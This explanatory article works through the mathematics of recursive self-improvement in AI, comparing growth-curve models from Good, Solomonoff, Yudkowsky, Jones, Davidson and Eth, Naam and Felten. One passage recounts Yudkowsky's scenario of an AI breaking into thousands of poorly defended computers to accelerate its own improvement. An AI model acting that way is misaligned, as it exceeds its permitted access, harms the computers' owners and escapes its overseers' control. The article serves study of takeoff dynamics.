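# Recursive self-improvement in AI and the shape of its growth curve

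## How a rule for the rate of improvement fixes the growth curve

In recursive self-improvement, artificial intelligence (AI) systems help build better AI systems, which then help build the next ones. The mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965, when he argued that a machine able to out-think people at everything could also design better machines than people can. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky popularised the term in the 2000s. The subject was hypothetical for decades, but AI companies now use their own models to write code and run experiments for the next models, and some publish figures on how much of this work their models do.

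A self-improvement loop feeds its output back into its input. This can produce exponential or explosive growth, but it can also produce linear growth or growth that slows year after year. People often assume that growth from such a loop must be exponential or explosive, partly because of examples like compound interest and epidemics. The shape of the curve depends largely on how much each improvement speeds up the next one, as a short equation can show.

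### What the term covers

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes a scale from the research institute Epoch AI for measuring AI's share of the work in building AI. At AL0, no AI takes part. At AL3, an AI system does large portions of a task under close human direction, and at AL4 it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At AL5, the system would find a problem, develop and test a solution, and put it into use with nobody involved. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, placed 26% of its AI research and development at AL4 in August 2026 and none at AL5. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) makes a similar distinction. The company claims to have an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, and hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028. People at OpenAI still set the research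 priorities.

The loop can also run through different parts of the technology. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical study of the subject, lists six routes, which fall into four groups:

- Chips. AI could develop new tools and processes for making faster chips, or better designs for the existing processes.
- Training methods. AI could make pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data, cheaper or more effective.
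- Model weights. These are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, and a model could find ways to fine-tune its own.
- Surrounding software. The "harness" is the program around a model that supplies its instructions and tools, and a model can rewrite it.

One round of the loop might take seconds for a harness and decades for a new generation of chip-making machines. Gains on one route don't necessarily carry over to the others.

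Authors disagree about what counts as recursive self-improvement. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses the term for everything from people doing almost all the work to AI doing all of it, and includes loops whose gains soon fizzle out. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves it for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and adds that "we are not there yet". *Lossy self-improvement*, an Interconnects essay by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, sets three conditions: the loop is closed, each new model yields bigger improvements than the last, and the loop keeps running without losing efficiency.

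"Recursive self-improvement" also has an older, stricter sense that is still in use. According to Lermen, in *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly*, Yudkowsky in 2008 meant a single AI that rewrites the algorithm it is running on, not a company whose AI researchers train a new model. *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?* calls these two senses "hard" and "easy".

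Cunningham (2026) collected six decades of definitions in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* and found that most terms in this literature appear only once. He and a colleague at METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, decided not to use "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term. They ask instead how strong the feedback is.

The inclusive sense of "recursive self-improvement" works best for studying growth curves because it leaves the shape of the curve open. If the definition included acceleration, "recursive self-improvement leads to acceleration" would be true by definition, and no measurement could count against it. But repeated optimisation alone does not make a process recursive, as Wen (2026) points out in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of the technical literature. A program that tunes another program a thousand times is recursive only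 if the gains also make the tuning better. Wen finds that existing systems can improve recursively in limited settings, but that no study has yet established self-improvement that accelerates reliably.

### The rule and its solutions

The simplest way to model the loop is to say that the speed of improvement depends on how good the system already is. Let A stand for capability. It helps to have something definite in mind, so take A to be algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance. A system with A = 2 does the same job as a system with A = 1 on half the computing power. (Other measures of the same progress can give differently shaped curves.)

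Now suppose that every doubling of A multiplies the speed of improvement by the same factor. If the factor is 2, a system twice as good improves twice as fast. If it is 1, better systems improve no faster than worse ones. If it is one half, every doubling of A makes further progress half as fast, as might happen when the easy discoveries run out. In symbols:

dA/dt = kA^p

The left-hand side is the speed, meaning the amount by which A rises per year. The constant k is the speed when A equals 1. The growth exponent p carries the feedback, since doubling A multiplies the speed by 2^p. (In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* the letter for this exponent is r.)

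To find the curve, divide both sides by A^p and add up the time that each small gain takes. With A = 1 at the start, the result is:

A(t) = (1 + (1 − p)kt)^(1/(1 − p))

At p = 1 this formula would divide by zero, and the solution is instead the exponential function A(t) = e^(kt), where e is about 2.718. When p is greater than 1, 1 − p is negative, so the bracket shrinks as time passes and reaches zero at t = 1/(k(p − 1)). The power outside the bracket is also negative, and a negative power of a number close to zero is very large, so A passes every finite level before that date. Mathematicians call this a finite-time blow-up or a singularity. Something the model leaves out would limit growth first, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* doubts that anyone in the field expects an actual infinity.

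The table below works out six cases with k = 1.

| Exponent p | Solution | Kind of growth | A at year 1 | A at year 5 | A at year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | √(1 + 2t) | slower than linear | 1.7 | 3.3 | 4.6 |
| 0 | 1 + t | linear | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| 1/2 | (1 + t/2)² | quadratic | 2.25 | 12.25 | 36 |
| 1 | e^t | exponential | 2.7 | 148 | about 22,000 |
| 1.5 | 1/(1 − t/2)² | hyperbolic | 4 | blow-up at year 2 | – |
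| 2 | 1/(1 − t) | hyperbolic | blow-up at year 1 | – | – |

All six systems start at the same level and the same speed. After ten years, the linear system has reached 11, the quadratic one 36 and the exponential one about 22,000. The two hyperbolic systems left the model's range long before then.

The names in the third column have more exact meanings than they do in everyday speech. Linear growth adds the same amount every year. Quadratic growth is proportional to the square of time. Exponential growth adds the same percentage every year, however small, so a savings account at 1% interest grows exponentially. In hyperbolic growth, A depends on the time left before a fixed date and shoots up as that time runs out.

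Quadratic growth is one point in a continuous range. For p between 0 and 1, capability in the long run follows time raised to the power 1/(1 − p). Growth is therefore quadratic at p = 1/2 and cubic at p = 2/3, and at p = 0.999 it follows the 1,000th power of time. Economists call exponential growth a knife-edge case of this rule because it requires p to equal exactly 1. At p = 0.99 the percentage growth rate eventually dwindles, and at p = 1.01 capability becomes infinite in a finite time, although with k = 1 this takes a hundred years.

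The constant k affects the timing of growth but not the type of curve. Halving k doubles every date in the table. A loop with a modest exponent and a high k can therefore stay ahead of one with a higher exponent and a lower k for a long time. For example, after ten years, linear growth with k = 1 reaches 11, while exponential growth with k = 0.1 reaches 2.7 and doesn't catch up until about year 36.

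The rule also assumes that k stays constant, which means no extra researchers or chips from outside. AI companies add both every year, and rising inputs can produce exponential growth on their own. If these inputs raise k by 10% a year and p is 1/2, A settles into growth of about 20% a year, but it would grow only quadratically once the inputs stopped rising. A record of exponential growth is therefore weak evidence that p equals 1.

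### Elasticity, and why feedback alone does not settle the curve

Researchers cannot observe p directly, so they estimate it as an elasticity. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines an elasticity as the percentage change in an output caused by a 1% change in one input, while the other inputs stay the same. In the rule above, the output is the speed of improvement and the input is A. A 1% increase in A changes the speed by about p%, so the elasticity is p.

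Elasticity is a useful concept because an economist can estimate it for this year without claiming that it will hold next year, whereas the power-law rule assumes a constant value. If the elasticity changes over time, a system can move from one row of the table towards another.

Cunningham and colleagues also split the elasticity into two channels by which better algorithms affect the search for still better ones. In the first, existing discoveries directly make the next ones easier or harder to find. In the second, better algorithms make AI systems more capable, and more capable systems do more research. The strength of the second channel is the product of the strengths of its two steps, and the overall elasticity is the sum of the two channels.

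Suppose, for illustration, that 1% better algorithms make AI systems 1% more capable, and that 1% more capable systems raise the speed of discovery by 0.8%. The AI channel then contributes 1 × 0.8 = 0.8. If the direct channel contributes −0.8, because each advance uses up easy ideas, the total is 0 and growth is linear. At −0.3 the total is 0.5 and growth is quadratic. At +0.2 the total is 1 and growth is exponential. At +0.5 the total is 1.3 and the curve becomes infinite after a little over three years (with k = 1). AI contributes the same amount to AI research in all four cases, so evidence that AI helps to build AI is not enough to distinguish linear growth from explosive growth without an estimate of how quickly improvements get harder to find.

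### Speed, acceleration and percentage growth

"AI progress is accelerating" can mean that the speed, the amount by which A rises per year, is increasing. It can also mean that the percentage growth rate, which is the speed divided by the current level of A, is increasing. Two people who disagree about the claim are sometimes both right because each is using a different meaning.

In the quadratic row of the table, the speed climbs from 1 a year at the start to 6 a year in year 10, which is acceleration in the physicist's sense. Over the same ten years, the percentage growth rate falls from 100% a year to about 17%, since 6 divided by 36 is one sixth. In the linear row, the speed stays constant and the percentage rate drops to 9%. Exponential growth has a rising speed and a constant percentage rate. The percentage rate rises only when p is above 1. With p = 1.5, it goes from 100% a year at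 the start to 200% after one year, and it passes 1,000% shortly before the blow-up.

The cases differ in how A's doubling time changes. Under the rule, each doubling takes 2^(1 − p) times as long as the one before.

| Exponent p | Speed | Percentage growth rate | Each new doubling takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0 | falls | falls | more than twice as long as the last |
| 0 | constant | falls | twice as long |
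| between 0 and 1 | rises | falls | longer, but less than twice as long |
| 1 | rises | constant | the same time |
| above 1 | rises | rises | less time |

The last row also shows why the curve blows up. With p = 2 and k = 1, the first doubling takes half a year, the second a quarter, the third an eighth, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into one year. This is possible only if improvement is continuous or the rounds of the loop can become arbitrarily short.

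By "self-sustaining acceleration", Cunningham and colleagues mean the case in the bottom row, where the percentage growth rate rises with capability while all outside inputs stay fixed. Lambert's second condition, that each new model yields bigger improvements than the last, is much easier to meet. If "bigger" refers to absolute amounts and rounds are of equal length, any exponent above 0 meets the condition, including the one that produces the quadratic curve.

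Popular accounts often mix up the two meanings. Financial Express' *Anthropic warns AI on the brink of building itself* gives a common account, in which an AI that becomes 10% smarter becomes 10% faster at making itself smarter, and the compounding leads to an "intelligence explosion". This description fits both meanings. If "faster" refers to the speed, a 10% gain in A brings a 10% gain in speed, so the elasticity is 1 and growth is exponential, with no blow-up at any date. If "faster" refers to the percentage growth rate, that rate rises in proportion to A, so the speed is proportional to A squared. Then p is 2, and with k = 1 the curve blows up within a year.

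It is hard to choose between such readings from a short record. With k = 1, the six systems in the first table have values of A between 1.095 and 1.111 about five weeks after the start, so a measurement with a 1% error could not reliably distinguish the slowest from the fastest. Their curves separate clearly only after A has doubled at least once or twice, and close exponents, such as 0.9 and 1.1, take even longer to tell apart.

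## The case for runaway growth

People who expect runaway growth from self-improving AI believe that p is greater than 1 in the rule above. The belief began as an argument in words, long before economists supplied a condition that anyone could check against data.

### From Good's argument to Solomonoff's equations

Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, though later authors usually date it to 1965) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Good defined this as a machine that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of these activities, he concluded that there would "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" and that people would never need to invent anything else.

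If the premises are true, the argument shows that machines will keep getting better, but not that there will be an explosion. Suppose the first machine has a capability of 1, the next 1.5 and the one after that 1.75, with each gain half the size of the last. Every machine is better than its designer, but none ever reaches 2. Even if the gains stay large, each may take longer to achieve than the last. Good's reasoning fits every row of the first table in the previous section, including p = −1, because A rises in all of them. An argument for an explosion also needs premises about how big the gains are and how long each one takes.

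In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), Ray Solomonoff, who had worked on machine learning and inference since the 1950s, applied the idea of recursive self-improvement to computer hardware. The computing power that a dollar could buy was then doubling about every four years, which he credited to at most several thousand scientists and engineers. He supposed that AI systems as able as these people would one day join them in improving the hardware that the systems themselves ran on.

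Let c be the size of the research community, human and artificial together, and let x be the computing power per dollar. Both equal 1 at the start. R is the yearly spending on artificial researchers. Then:

dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = 0.173c

In the first equation, money buys researchers, and each dollar buys more of them as computing gets cheaper. In the second, the percentage growth rate of x is proportional to the number of researchers. The constant 0.173 gives the four-year doubling when c is 1. Once there are as many artificial researchers as human ones, c is 2 and a doubling takes two years.

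Combining the two equations gives dc/dt = 0.087(c² − 1) + R. When c is large, it grows at a rate roughly proportional to its square, so the research community grows hyperbolically and becomes infinite at a finite date, whatever the level of spending above zero. If a year's spending at the starting prices would buy a second research community as large as the human one, this takes about four and a half years. At a tenth of that budget it takes about 11 years, and at a hundredth about 21 and a half, so a 99% cut delays it by only 17 years.

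Solomonoff guessed that hardware equal to one human brain cost ten million dollars in 1985 and that ten thousand such machines would cost 100 million dollars forty years later. If spending continued at ten million dollars a year from then on, his equations reached infinity in 11 years. He did not expect anything to become infinite, and wrote that infinities in science usually mean the equations have stopped being valid. The weak point in his own was the assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper. It had done so only because engineers had moved from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits, and he admitted that his confidence in further inventions was a kind of faith. He still thought a hundredfold growth in those 11 years very likely, after which a century's discoveries might arrive in a single year.

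*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives a simpler version of the model. AI does all the research on chips and always runs on the newest ones, so each doubling of chip speed also doubles the speed of the researchers. If the first doubling takes 2 years, the next takes 1 year and the one after that 6 months. All the doublings take 4 years in total. This is the p = 2 case of the rule.

The roboticist Hans Moravec later found that a blow-up doesn't require the chips to improve exponentially from one generation to the next. Suppose the second generation is 4 times as fast as the first, the third 9 times, and the nth n² times. The generations then take 2 years, 6 months, about 2.7 months and so on, and infinitely many of them fit into about 3.3 years. If the nth generation is only n times as fast as the first, they take 2 years, 1 year, 8 months, 6 months and so on. The total of these times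 grows without limit, so there is no blow-up.

Solomonoff's conclusion depends heavily on an assumption in his equations that doubling the speed of chips always takes the same amount of research. If each doubling took twice as much research as the one before, twice as many researchers would need the same time for it, and the simpler series would run 2 years, 2 years, 2 years, which is ordinary exponential growth. If each doubling took three times as much research as the one before, it would take one and a half times as long.

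### Yudkowsky's claim that growth must flatline or blow up

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Hard Takeoff*, argued that an AI redesigning its own algorithms would probably either "peter out rapidly" or "go FOOM", his word for an explosion. He used bonds to show how feedback changes the type of growth curve. Interest on a bond is the same every year if the owner spends it, but grows exponentially if the owner buys more bonds with it. The AI's loop is much longer, since its design skill produces better algorithms, which in turn improve its design skill. An outcome between fizzling out and exploding would need a law of diminishing returns of exactly the right strength, and Yudkowsky called this narrow gap the "soft takeoff keyhole".

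He made the same point about Moore's law, the long exponential improvement in computer chips. Human brains stayed the same while they produced that curve. He thought it would be odd if the curve kept its shape once the improving computers did the research themselves.

The curves with p below 1 are a problem for this view. At p = 1/2 and k = 1, capability reaches 36 after ten years, 121 after twenty and about 2,600 after a hundred. It never flattens out or blows up. The same is true of every exponent between 0 and 1, so this kind of growth doesn't need a precise exponent, as exactly exponential growth does.

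In the discussion under his post, Yudkowsky made a more defensible claim, that AI would miss the human timescale by progressing either so slowly that it looked stuck or too fast for people to follow. Whether this is true depends on k as well as p. With p = 1/2, a thousandfold gain takes 61 years if k is 1 and about seven months if k is 100. The gain takes between one and thirty years only if k is between about 2 and 61.

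This range looks narrow to somebody who thinks k could take almost any value. Yudkowsky had a reason to think so, because processors in 2008 ran about two billion steps a second, while a neuron fires at most about a hundred times a second, which is 20 million times slower. The range looks much wider to somebody who starts from the present pace of AI research, where training runs take weeks or months. One commenter on the post made a similar objection, arguing that people will do all the work of improving AI until it is very capable, so the loop will start at a human pace.

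Yudkowsky also described how a slow loop might suddenly become a fast one. An AI that is improving too slowly for anyone to notice could break into thousands of poorly defended computers, or rent them. From then on, every improvement to its code would take effect on all of them. He compared this to a uranium pile, where adding more uranium can start a chain reaction even though each atom still splits in the same way. Under the power-law rule, the comparison is only partly right, because extra computing power raises k but leaves p unchanged. A loop with p = 1/2 would run faster but still not explode.

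He declined to put numbers on any of this because he expected too many bottlenecks, lucky finds and sudden insights along the way. He accepted that physics sets limits, but thought his prediction would hold as long as they lie far above the human brain. He left open how quickly improvements get harder to find, and which of his two outcomes follows depends on that rate.

### Jones's research equation and the threshold

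Economists had been working on this question for their own reasons. In 1995 Charles Jones proposed an equation for the growth of technology that includes both the number of researchers and the growing difficulty of their work. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives it in this form:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1 − β)

A is the level of technology, here algorithmic efficiency, and L is the number of researchers. The constant δ sets how productive each researcher is.

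The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for crowding among researchers. Two teams may make the same discovery, and large groups are hard to coordinate, so λ is at most 1. If λ is 0.7, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by 62%.

The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder ideas become to find as efficiency rises. If β is 0, a research community of fixed size produces the same percentage growth forever, as in Solomonoff's equations. If β is 0.5, each doubling of efficiency cuts that community's percentage growth rate to 71% of what it was.

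With a fixed number of human researchers, the exponent on A is 1 − β. This is below 1 whenever ideas get harder to find, so technology grows more slowly than exponentially. But technology has grown exponentially for a long time, which Jones attributed to exponential growth in the population and, with it, the number of researchers. If L grows by n per cent a year, A's growth rate settles at n × λ/β per cent a year.

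Human population growth may be a historical example of a closed loop. The economist Michael Kremer found in 1993 that over the last million years the population's growth rate was roughly proportional to its size. In his model, more people have more ideas, those ideas improve technology, and better technology feeds more people, which leads to hyperbolic growth.

AI could close the loop again because AI researchers run on computers. If C is the amount of computing power available for research, then:

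L = C × A

Doubling A means that the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Putting C × A in place of L gives:

dA/dt = δ (CA)^λ A^(1 − β) = δ C^λ A^(1 + λ − β)

If C is fixed, δC^λ is a constant that takes the place of k, which gives the rule from the previous section with p = 1 + λ − β. Of the two channels described there, λ represents the one through AI researchers and 1 − β represents the direct one. Growth runs away if p is above 1, which means that λ is larger than β. Equivalently, the ratio r = λ/β, known as the returns to research, must be above 1.

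The reason the threshold is 1 is easier to see if we ignore crowding. Suppose the total amount of research done on AI software doubles. Efficiency then doubles r times, and so does the number of AI researchers. Doubling the total again takes twice as much research. If r is above 1, the workforce has more than doubled, so this doubling takes less time than the last one, and if r is below 1, it takes more.

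This version of the argument has a big advantage over Good's and Yudkowsky's. Because r also applies to human research, researchers can estimate it today by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes this as the conventional way to tell whether the loop would explode, but warns that a sudden large increase in AI researchers may be much harder to use in parallel than past human researchers were.

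The table below compares three loops on either side of the threshold. Each starts with an efficiency of 1 and takes one year for its first doubling.

| | p = 0.9 | p = 1 | p = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ − β | −0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Second doubling takes | 1.072 years | 1 year | 0.933 years |
| Efficiency after 5 years | 21 | 32 | 59 |
| Efficiency after 10 years | about 220 | about 1,000 | about 65,000 |
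| Efficiency after 15 years | about 1,500 | about 33,000 | already past the blow-up |

At p = 1.1, each doubling takes 0.933 times as long as the last, so infinitely many doublings take a total of 1/(1 − 0.933), or about 15 years. At p = 0.9, each takes 1.072 times as long, and the total time grows without limit. But the second doubling takes 49 weeks in the first case and 56 in the second, and a small mistake in estimating λ or β can turn one forecast into the other. Even at p = 0.9, the loop makes AI 1,500 times as efficient in fifteen years.

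### What Davidson and his co-authors conclude

The researcher Tom Davidson and several co-authors have done much of the recent work on this threshold. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), by Davidson and Daniel Eth, considers AI systems that can do all the work of improving AI software. It assumes that hardware stays fixed, so only better software can speed up progress. If progress then keeps accelerating, Davidson and Eth call it a "software intelligence explosion".

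A model in which AI systems write research papers illustrates the threshold. It starts with one AI, which writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double efficiency, so the same chips can then run two AIs.

| | Papers needed for each doubling | Months each doubling takes |
|---|---|---|
| Growth fizzles | 2, 6, 18 | 2, 3, 4.5 |
| Growth is exponential | 2, 4, 8 | 2, 2, 2 |
| Growth explodes | 2, 3, 4.5 | 2, 1.5, 1.1 |

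Improvements get harder to find in all three rows. In the first row (p of about 0.4), each doubling needs three times as many papers as the last, so having twice as many AIs isn't enough to keep up. In the third (p of about 1.4), each doubling needs only one and a half times as many papers as the last, and all the doublings happen within eight months.

Forethought estimated in 2025 that AI software efficiency was doubling about every six months. Full automation might cut this to a month or two, because the computing power used to train a leading model can then run many copies of it. The estimate was hundreds of thousands of copies at the time and many millions within a few years. Eth and Davidson caution that the first AI systems to match human experts may need thousands of seconds to do what an expert does in one second of thought, in which case ten million copies would do the work of only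 a few thousand people.

Starting from a doubling time of one month, they worked out two cases. With r = 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, and software becomes about 30 times as efficient in a little under a year. They thought this might be roughly as fast as AI was already improving from software and hardware together, but starting from far more capable systems. With r = 3, each doubling takes 63% as long as the last, so the next four take 19, 12, 8 and 5 days, and the whole series would be over in less than three months.

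They estimated from past data that r was about 1 to 4. They lowered this to between 0.5 and 2 for a world with fixed hardware, since researchers may have needed ever more computing power to find better algorithms. This range lies on both sides of the threshold, and they conclude that an explosion seems "at least decently likely", though nobody can be confident either way. They also concede that their formula, which keeps r constant, may not describe software research correctly. Most of the evidence for it is indirect, drawn from the economy as a whole and from industries such as shipbuilding and solar panels.

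Eth and Davidson don't expect growth to continue to infinity. There is a limit to what fixed hardware can do, so r must eventually fall below 1 and, at the physical limits, reach 0. They see no reason why these limits should lie just above human ability. People are probably just the first species on Earth clever enough to do science. Training a leading AI system will also probably take far more computation than a human brain performs by adulthood, which suggests plenty of room for better algorithms.

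They also found a way for growth to pass through Yudkowsky's keyhole and stay close to exponential. This could happen if people kept slowing AI research when growth seemed too fast and speeding it up when growth seemed too slow. Governments did something similar with restrictions during the COVID pandemic.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, extended the analysis from AI software to the whole economy. This adds two more kinds of feedback: progress in one field of research can help the others, and a richer economy can pay for more research. They found that growth becomes explosive if all the feedback combined is strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

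The feedback loops in software and chip research can together produce runaway growth even if neither would by itself. Suppose AI does all the research in both fields, and r is 0.6 in each. When total research in both fields doubles, software efficiency doubles 0.6 times and so does chip performance. The number of AI researchers depends on the product of the two, so it doubles 1.2 times, which is above the threshold of 1. This assumes that the better chips are available at once and in the same numbers. An r slightly below 1 for software therefore doesn't rule out runaway growth.

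Davidson and colleagues ran a simulation based on trends in AI progress. With software research fully automated and other sectors 5% automated, the simulation reached a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks did not change this result as long as AI took over further tasks quickly enough. The six-year figure assumes fully automated software research, which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI claims to have achieved. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a summary for a wider audience, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues write only that AI models which develop their successors "may trigger" an intelligence explosion.

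### More researchers or better ones

In this modern version, A stands for efficiency. If A rises to 1,000, the same chips can run a thousand times as many AI researchers, each as clever as before. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* notes that this model describes an efficiency explosion, or more precisely a labour explosion, rather than an intelligence explosion. It treats the model as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on making themselves more intelligent, and presumably would whenever that helped more than improving efficiency.

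Solomonoff and Yudkowsky both thought this would make a large difference. In an afterthought to his paper, Solomonoff argued that a machine with n times the capacity would be far more than n times as productive, because its parts could share everything they know, while human scientists have to explain themselves in words. Yudkowsky observed that four chimpanzees can't match one human, although a human brain is only about four times as large as a chimpanzee's. If they are right, the speed of research rises faster with intelligence than with the number of researchers, and an explosion could still happen even if r is somewhat below 1 when only efficiency gains are counted. Forethought guesses that counting gains in capability as well as efficiency might double r.

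But efficiency could also explode without intelligence increasing much. As *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* notes, much recent progress has come from training on tasks where a computer can check the answer. Even with unlimited computing power, today's types of system might not get much better at tasks that lack such a check. They could then become almost free to run and still be worse than people at some intellectual work, including parts of AI research.

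## The case for growth slower than exponential

Critics of the runaway argument think each improvement to an AI system adds more to the difficulty of further improvements than to the system's ability to make them, which would put p below 1. Some expect linear progress (p = 0), and others expect a ceiling that progress can approach but never pass. A few of their arguments are about k, so they affect only the predicted timing.

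### How quickly gains shrink

Good's argument is consistent with gains that shrink at every step, and how fast they shrink determines whether capability has an upper limit. Suppose an AI system's first round of self-improvement makes it 10% more capable, and each later round adds half the previous percentage (5%, then 2.5%, then 1.25%). Its capability rises from 1 to 1.1, then to 1.1 × 1.05 = 1.155, then to 1.184 and 1.199. It never exceeds about 1.21, however many rounds follow.

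If step n adds 10%/n instead of a constant 10%, the gains are 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on. Both series start with a 10% gain, but only the constant one produces exponential growth.

| Steps taken | Each gain is half the last | Step n adds 10%/n |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.155 | 1.155 |
| 10 | 1.213 | 1.33 |
| 1,000 | 1.214 | 2.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.214 | 4.2 |

Capability in the right-hand column has no ceiling, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. But it rises only as roughly the tenth root of the number of steps, so doubling capability takes about a thousand times as many steps. If all steps take the same time, this is the power-law rule with p = −9.

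Gains of this kind don't have to be tiny. If step n adds 100%/n, capability after n steps is n + 1, which is linear growth. With 200%/n, growth is quadratic. Growth over time also depends on how long each step takes. If the steps got shorter fast enough, even the 10%/n series would pass every level by a fixed date. The halving series, however, would stay below 1.214 even if every step were instantaneous.

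### Naam's argument from complexity

The science-fiction writer Ramez Naam argued in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears* (2014) that growth has a ceiling. His example was chemistry, where simulating molecules is still hard even though a dollar buys trillions of times more computing power than in the 1950s. Exact calculations are infeasible for more than a few electrons. Even with the fastest approximations, doubling the size of the problem quadruples the work, which makes it an N² problem. Naam asked what would happen if the same were true of designing a mind.

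His original answer was that an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself. This can't be right, because the AI would then be a worse designer than the less intelligent team. He had divided by the square root of 2 when he should have multiplied. In the current version of his essay, the AI designs a successor 40% more intelligent than itself, which designs one 19% more intelligent again, and so on until the first AI's intelligence has been doubled.

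These numbers assume that the human team has an intelligence of 1 and its first AI an intelligence of 2. The AI can do twice as much design work as the team, and on an N² problem doubling the work multiplies the result by √2, so it builds a machine with an intelligence of 2 × 1.41 = 2.83. That machine is 1.41 times as able as its designer, so the next one improves by a factor of √1.41, or 1.19, to 3.36. The two after that reach 3.67 and 3.83, and no later machine passes 4. The percentage gains roughly halve each time, as in the series with the ceiling.

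Paul Baumbart, a reader of Naam's blog, charted other assumptions about difficulty. The table below uses his starting point, in which a designer of intelligence 1 can build a machine of intelligence 2.

| Difficulty of building a mind of level N | First machine | Second | Third | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N | 2 | 4 | 8 | none |
| N^1.1 | 2 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 2,048 |
| N² | 2 | 2.83 | 3.36 | 4 |
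| N³ | 2 | 2.52 | 2.72 | 2.83 |
| e^N | 2 | 2.69 | 2.99 | 3.15 |

Naam concluded that there is no takeoff unless difficulty grows linearly or almost linearly with intelligence. But if difficulty grows as N^1.1, the machines become a thousand times as intelligent as the team in about 25 generations, which most people would call a takeoff.

The ceilings also depend on the questionable assumption that every machine gets the same amount of time and designs its successor from scratch. On an N² problem, a machine at level 4 uses all its time designing another machine of level 4. Real researchers build on their predecessors' work. Suppose that reaching level N takes N² units of work in total, and that a machine at level N does N units a year. Getting from 10 to 11 takes 121 − 100 = 21 units, or about two years. Getting from 100 to 101 takes 201 units, also about two years. Progress is then roughly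 linear and has no ceiling.

More generally, if the total work needed to reach intelligence N rises as N^d, then intelligence grows at a rate proportional to N^p, where p = 2 − d. A linear problem (d = 1) gives exponential growth, while N^1.1 gives p = 0.9, N² gives p = 0 and N³ gives p = −1. Growth in this model has no ceiling, contrary to Naam, but he is right that it stays slower than exponential whenever difficulty rises faster than linearly, provided that the AI's resources are fixed and its research speed is proportional to its intelligence.

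### What Gwern and Hertling replied

In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern disputes the inference from complexity theory to real problems. The theory's most discouraging results concern exact answers in the worst case, and people rarely need those. Finding the shortest route through a list of cities is famously intractable, yet by 2007 there was a known route through 1,904,711 cities that was at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible one. Naam had also used protein folding as an example of a hard problem, and Gwern points to AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind system that learned to predict the shapes of proteins.

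Gwern adds that two designers can face the same scaling law and still differ enormously in speed, because one has better code or specialised chips. An AI could also obtain more computers, whereas Naam's calculation holds resources fixed. A small advantage at solving problems may also have large real-world effects, especially if it compounds or if many copies of the AI share it.

Only the point about approximation directly affects the exponent, p. A good enough approximation can raise p by turning an N³ problem into an N² one, or an N² problem into a nearly linear one. Faster code and more computers raise k, which can still matter a great deal. Even on an N² problem, a million times as much computing power gives a thousandfold gain in the same time. But somebody has to supply the computers, so the loop alone does not produce this growth. The consequences of small advantages are a separate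 question from how fast intelligence grows.

The novelist William Hertling agreed with Naam that an AI wouldn't surpass people in days or weeks, and gave another reason. Suppose the first AI needs 10,000 computers and wants to test 1,000 ideas for improving itself. Each test needs so much hardware that the AI can't run many at once. If each idea takes 10 hours of training and 2 hours of testing, trying them one after another takes 12,000 hours, or about 1.4 years.

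Hertling nevertheless expected a slower takeoff through copying. If chips kept doubling in power every 18 months, the AI would need only about 100 computers after ten years and a single one after twenty. By then, there could be a population of such systems. This growth is exponential, but it comes from better chips and doesn't require the AI to improve its own design.

Naam's argument still holds as a conditional. If improving AI is harder than linear, and neither new methods nor outside resources change this, growth is slower than exponential. He supported the condition with an analogy to chemistry, not a measurement. His other example instead suggests exponential growth. He describes Intel as a superhuman intelligence that uses people and computers to design better computers, and observes that its doubling time has stayed roughly constant. However, Intel did not achieve this with fixed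 resources.

### Felten's logarithm

The computer scientist Edward Felten proposed a model without a ceiling in a 2018 post for CITP, Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy. He started from chess programs. Over more than thirty years their computing power and the performance of their algorithms grew exponentially, but their Elo ratings rose along a nearly straight line. (Elo is the standard measure of playing strength, and a program rated 100 points above another should beat it 64% of the time.)

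Felten asked what would happen if designing machines were like playing chess, so that multiplying a designer's intelligence only adds to its performance. The speed of improvement would then be proportional to the logarithm of intelligence:

dI/dt = log I

The table applies this equation with a starting intelligence of 10 and base-10 logarithms, so the starting speed is 1 unit a year.

| Intelligence | Speed per year | Year reached | Year reached at a constant speed of 1 |
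|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 2 | 55 | 90 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 395 | 990 |
| 10,000 | 4 | 2,855 | 9,990 |

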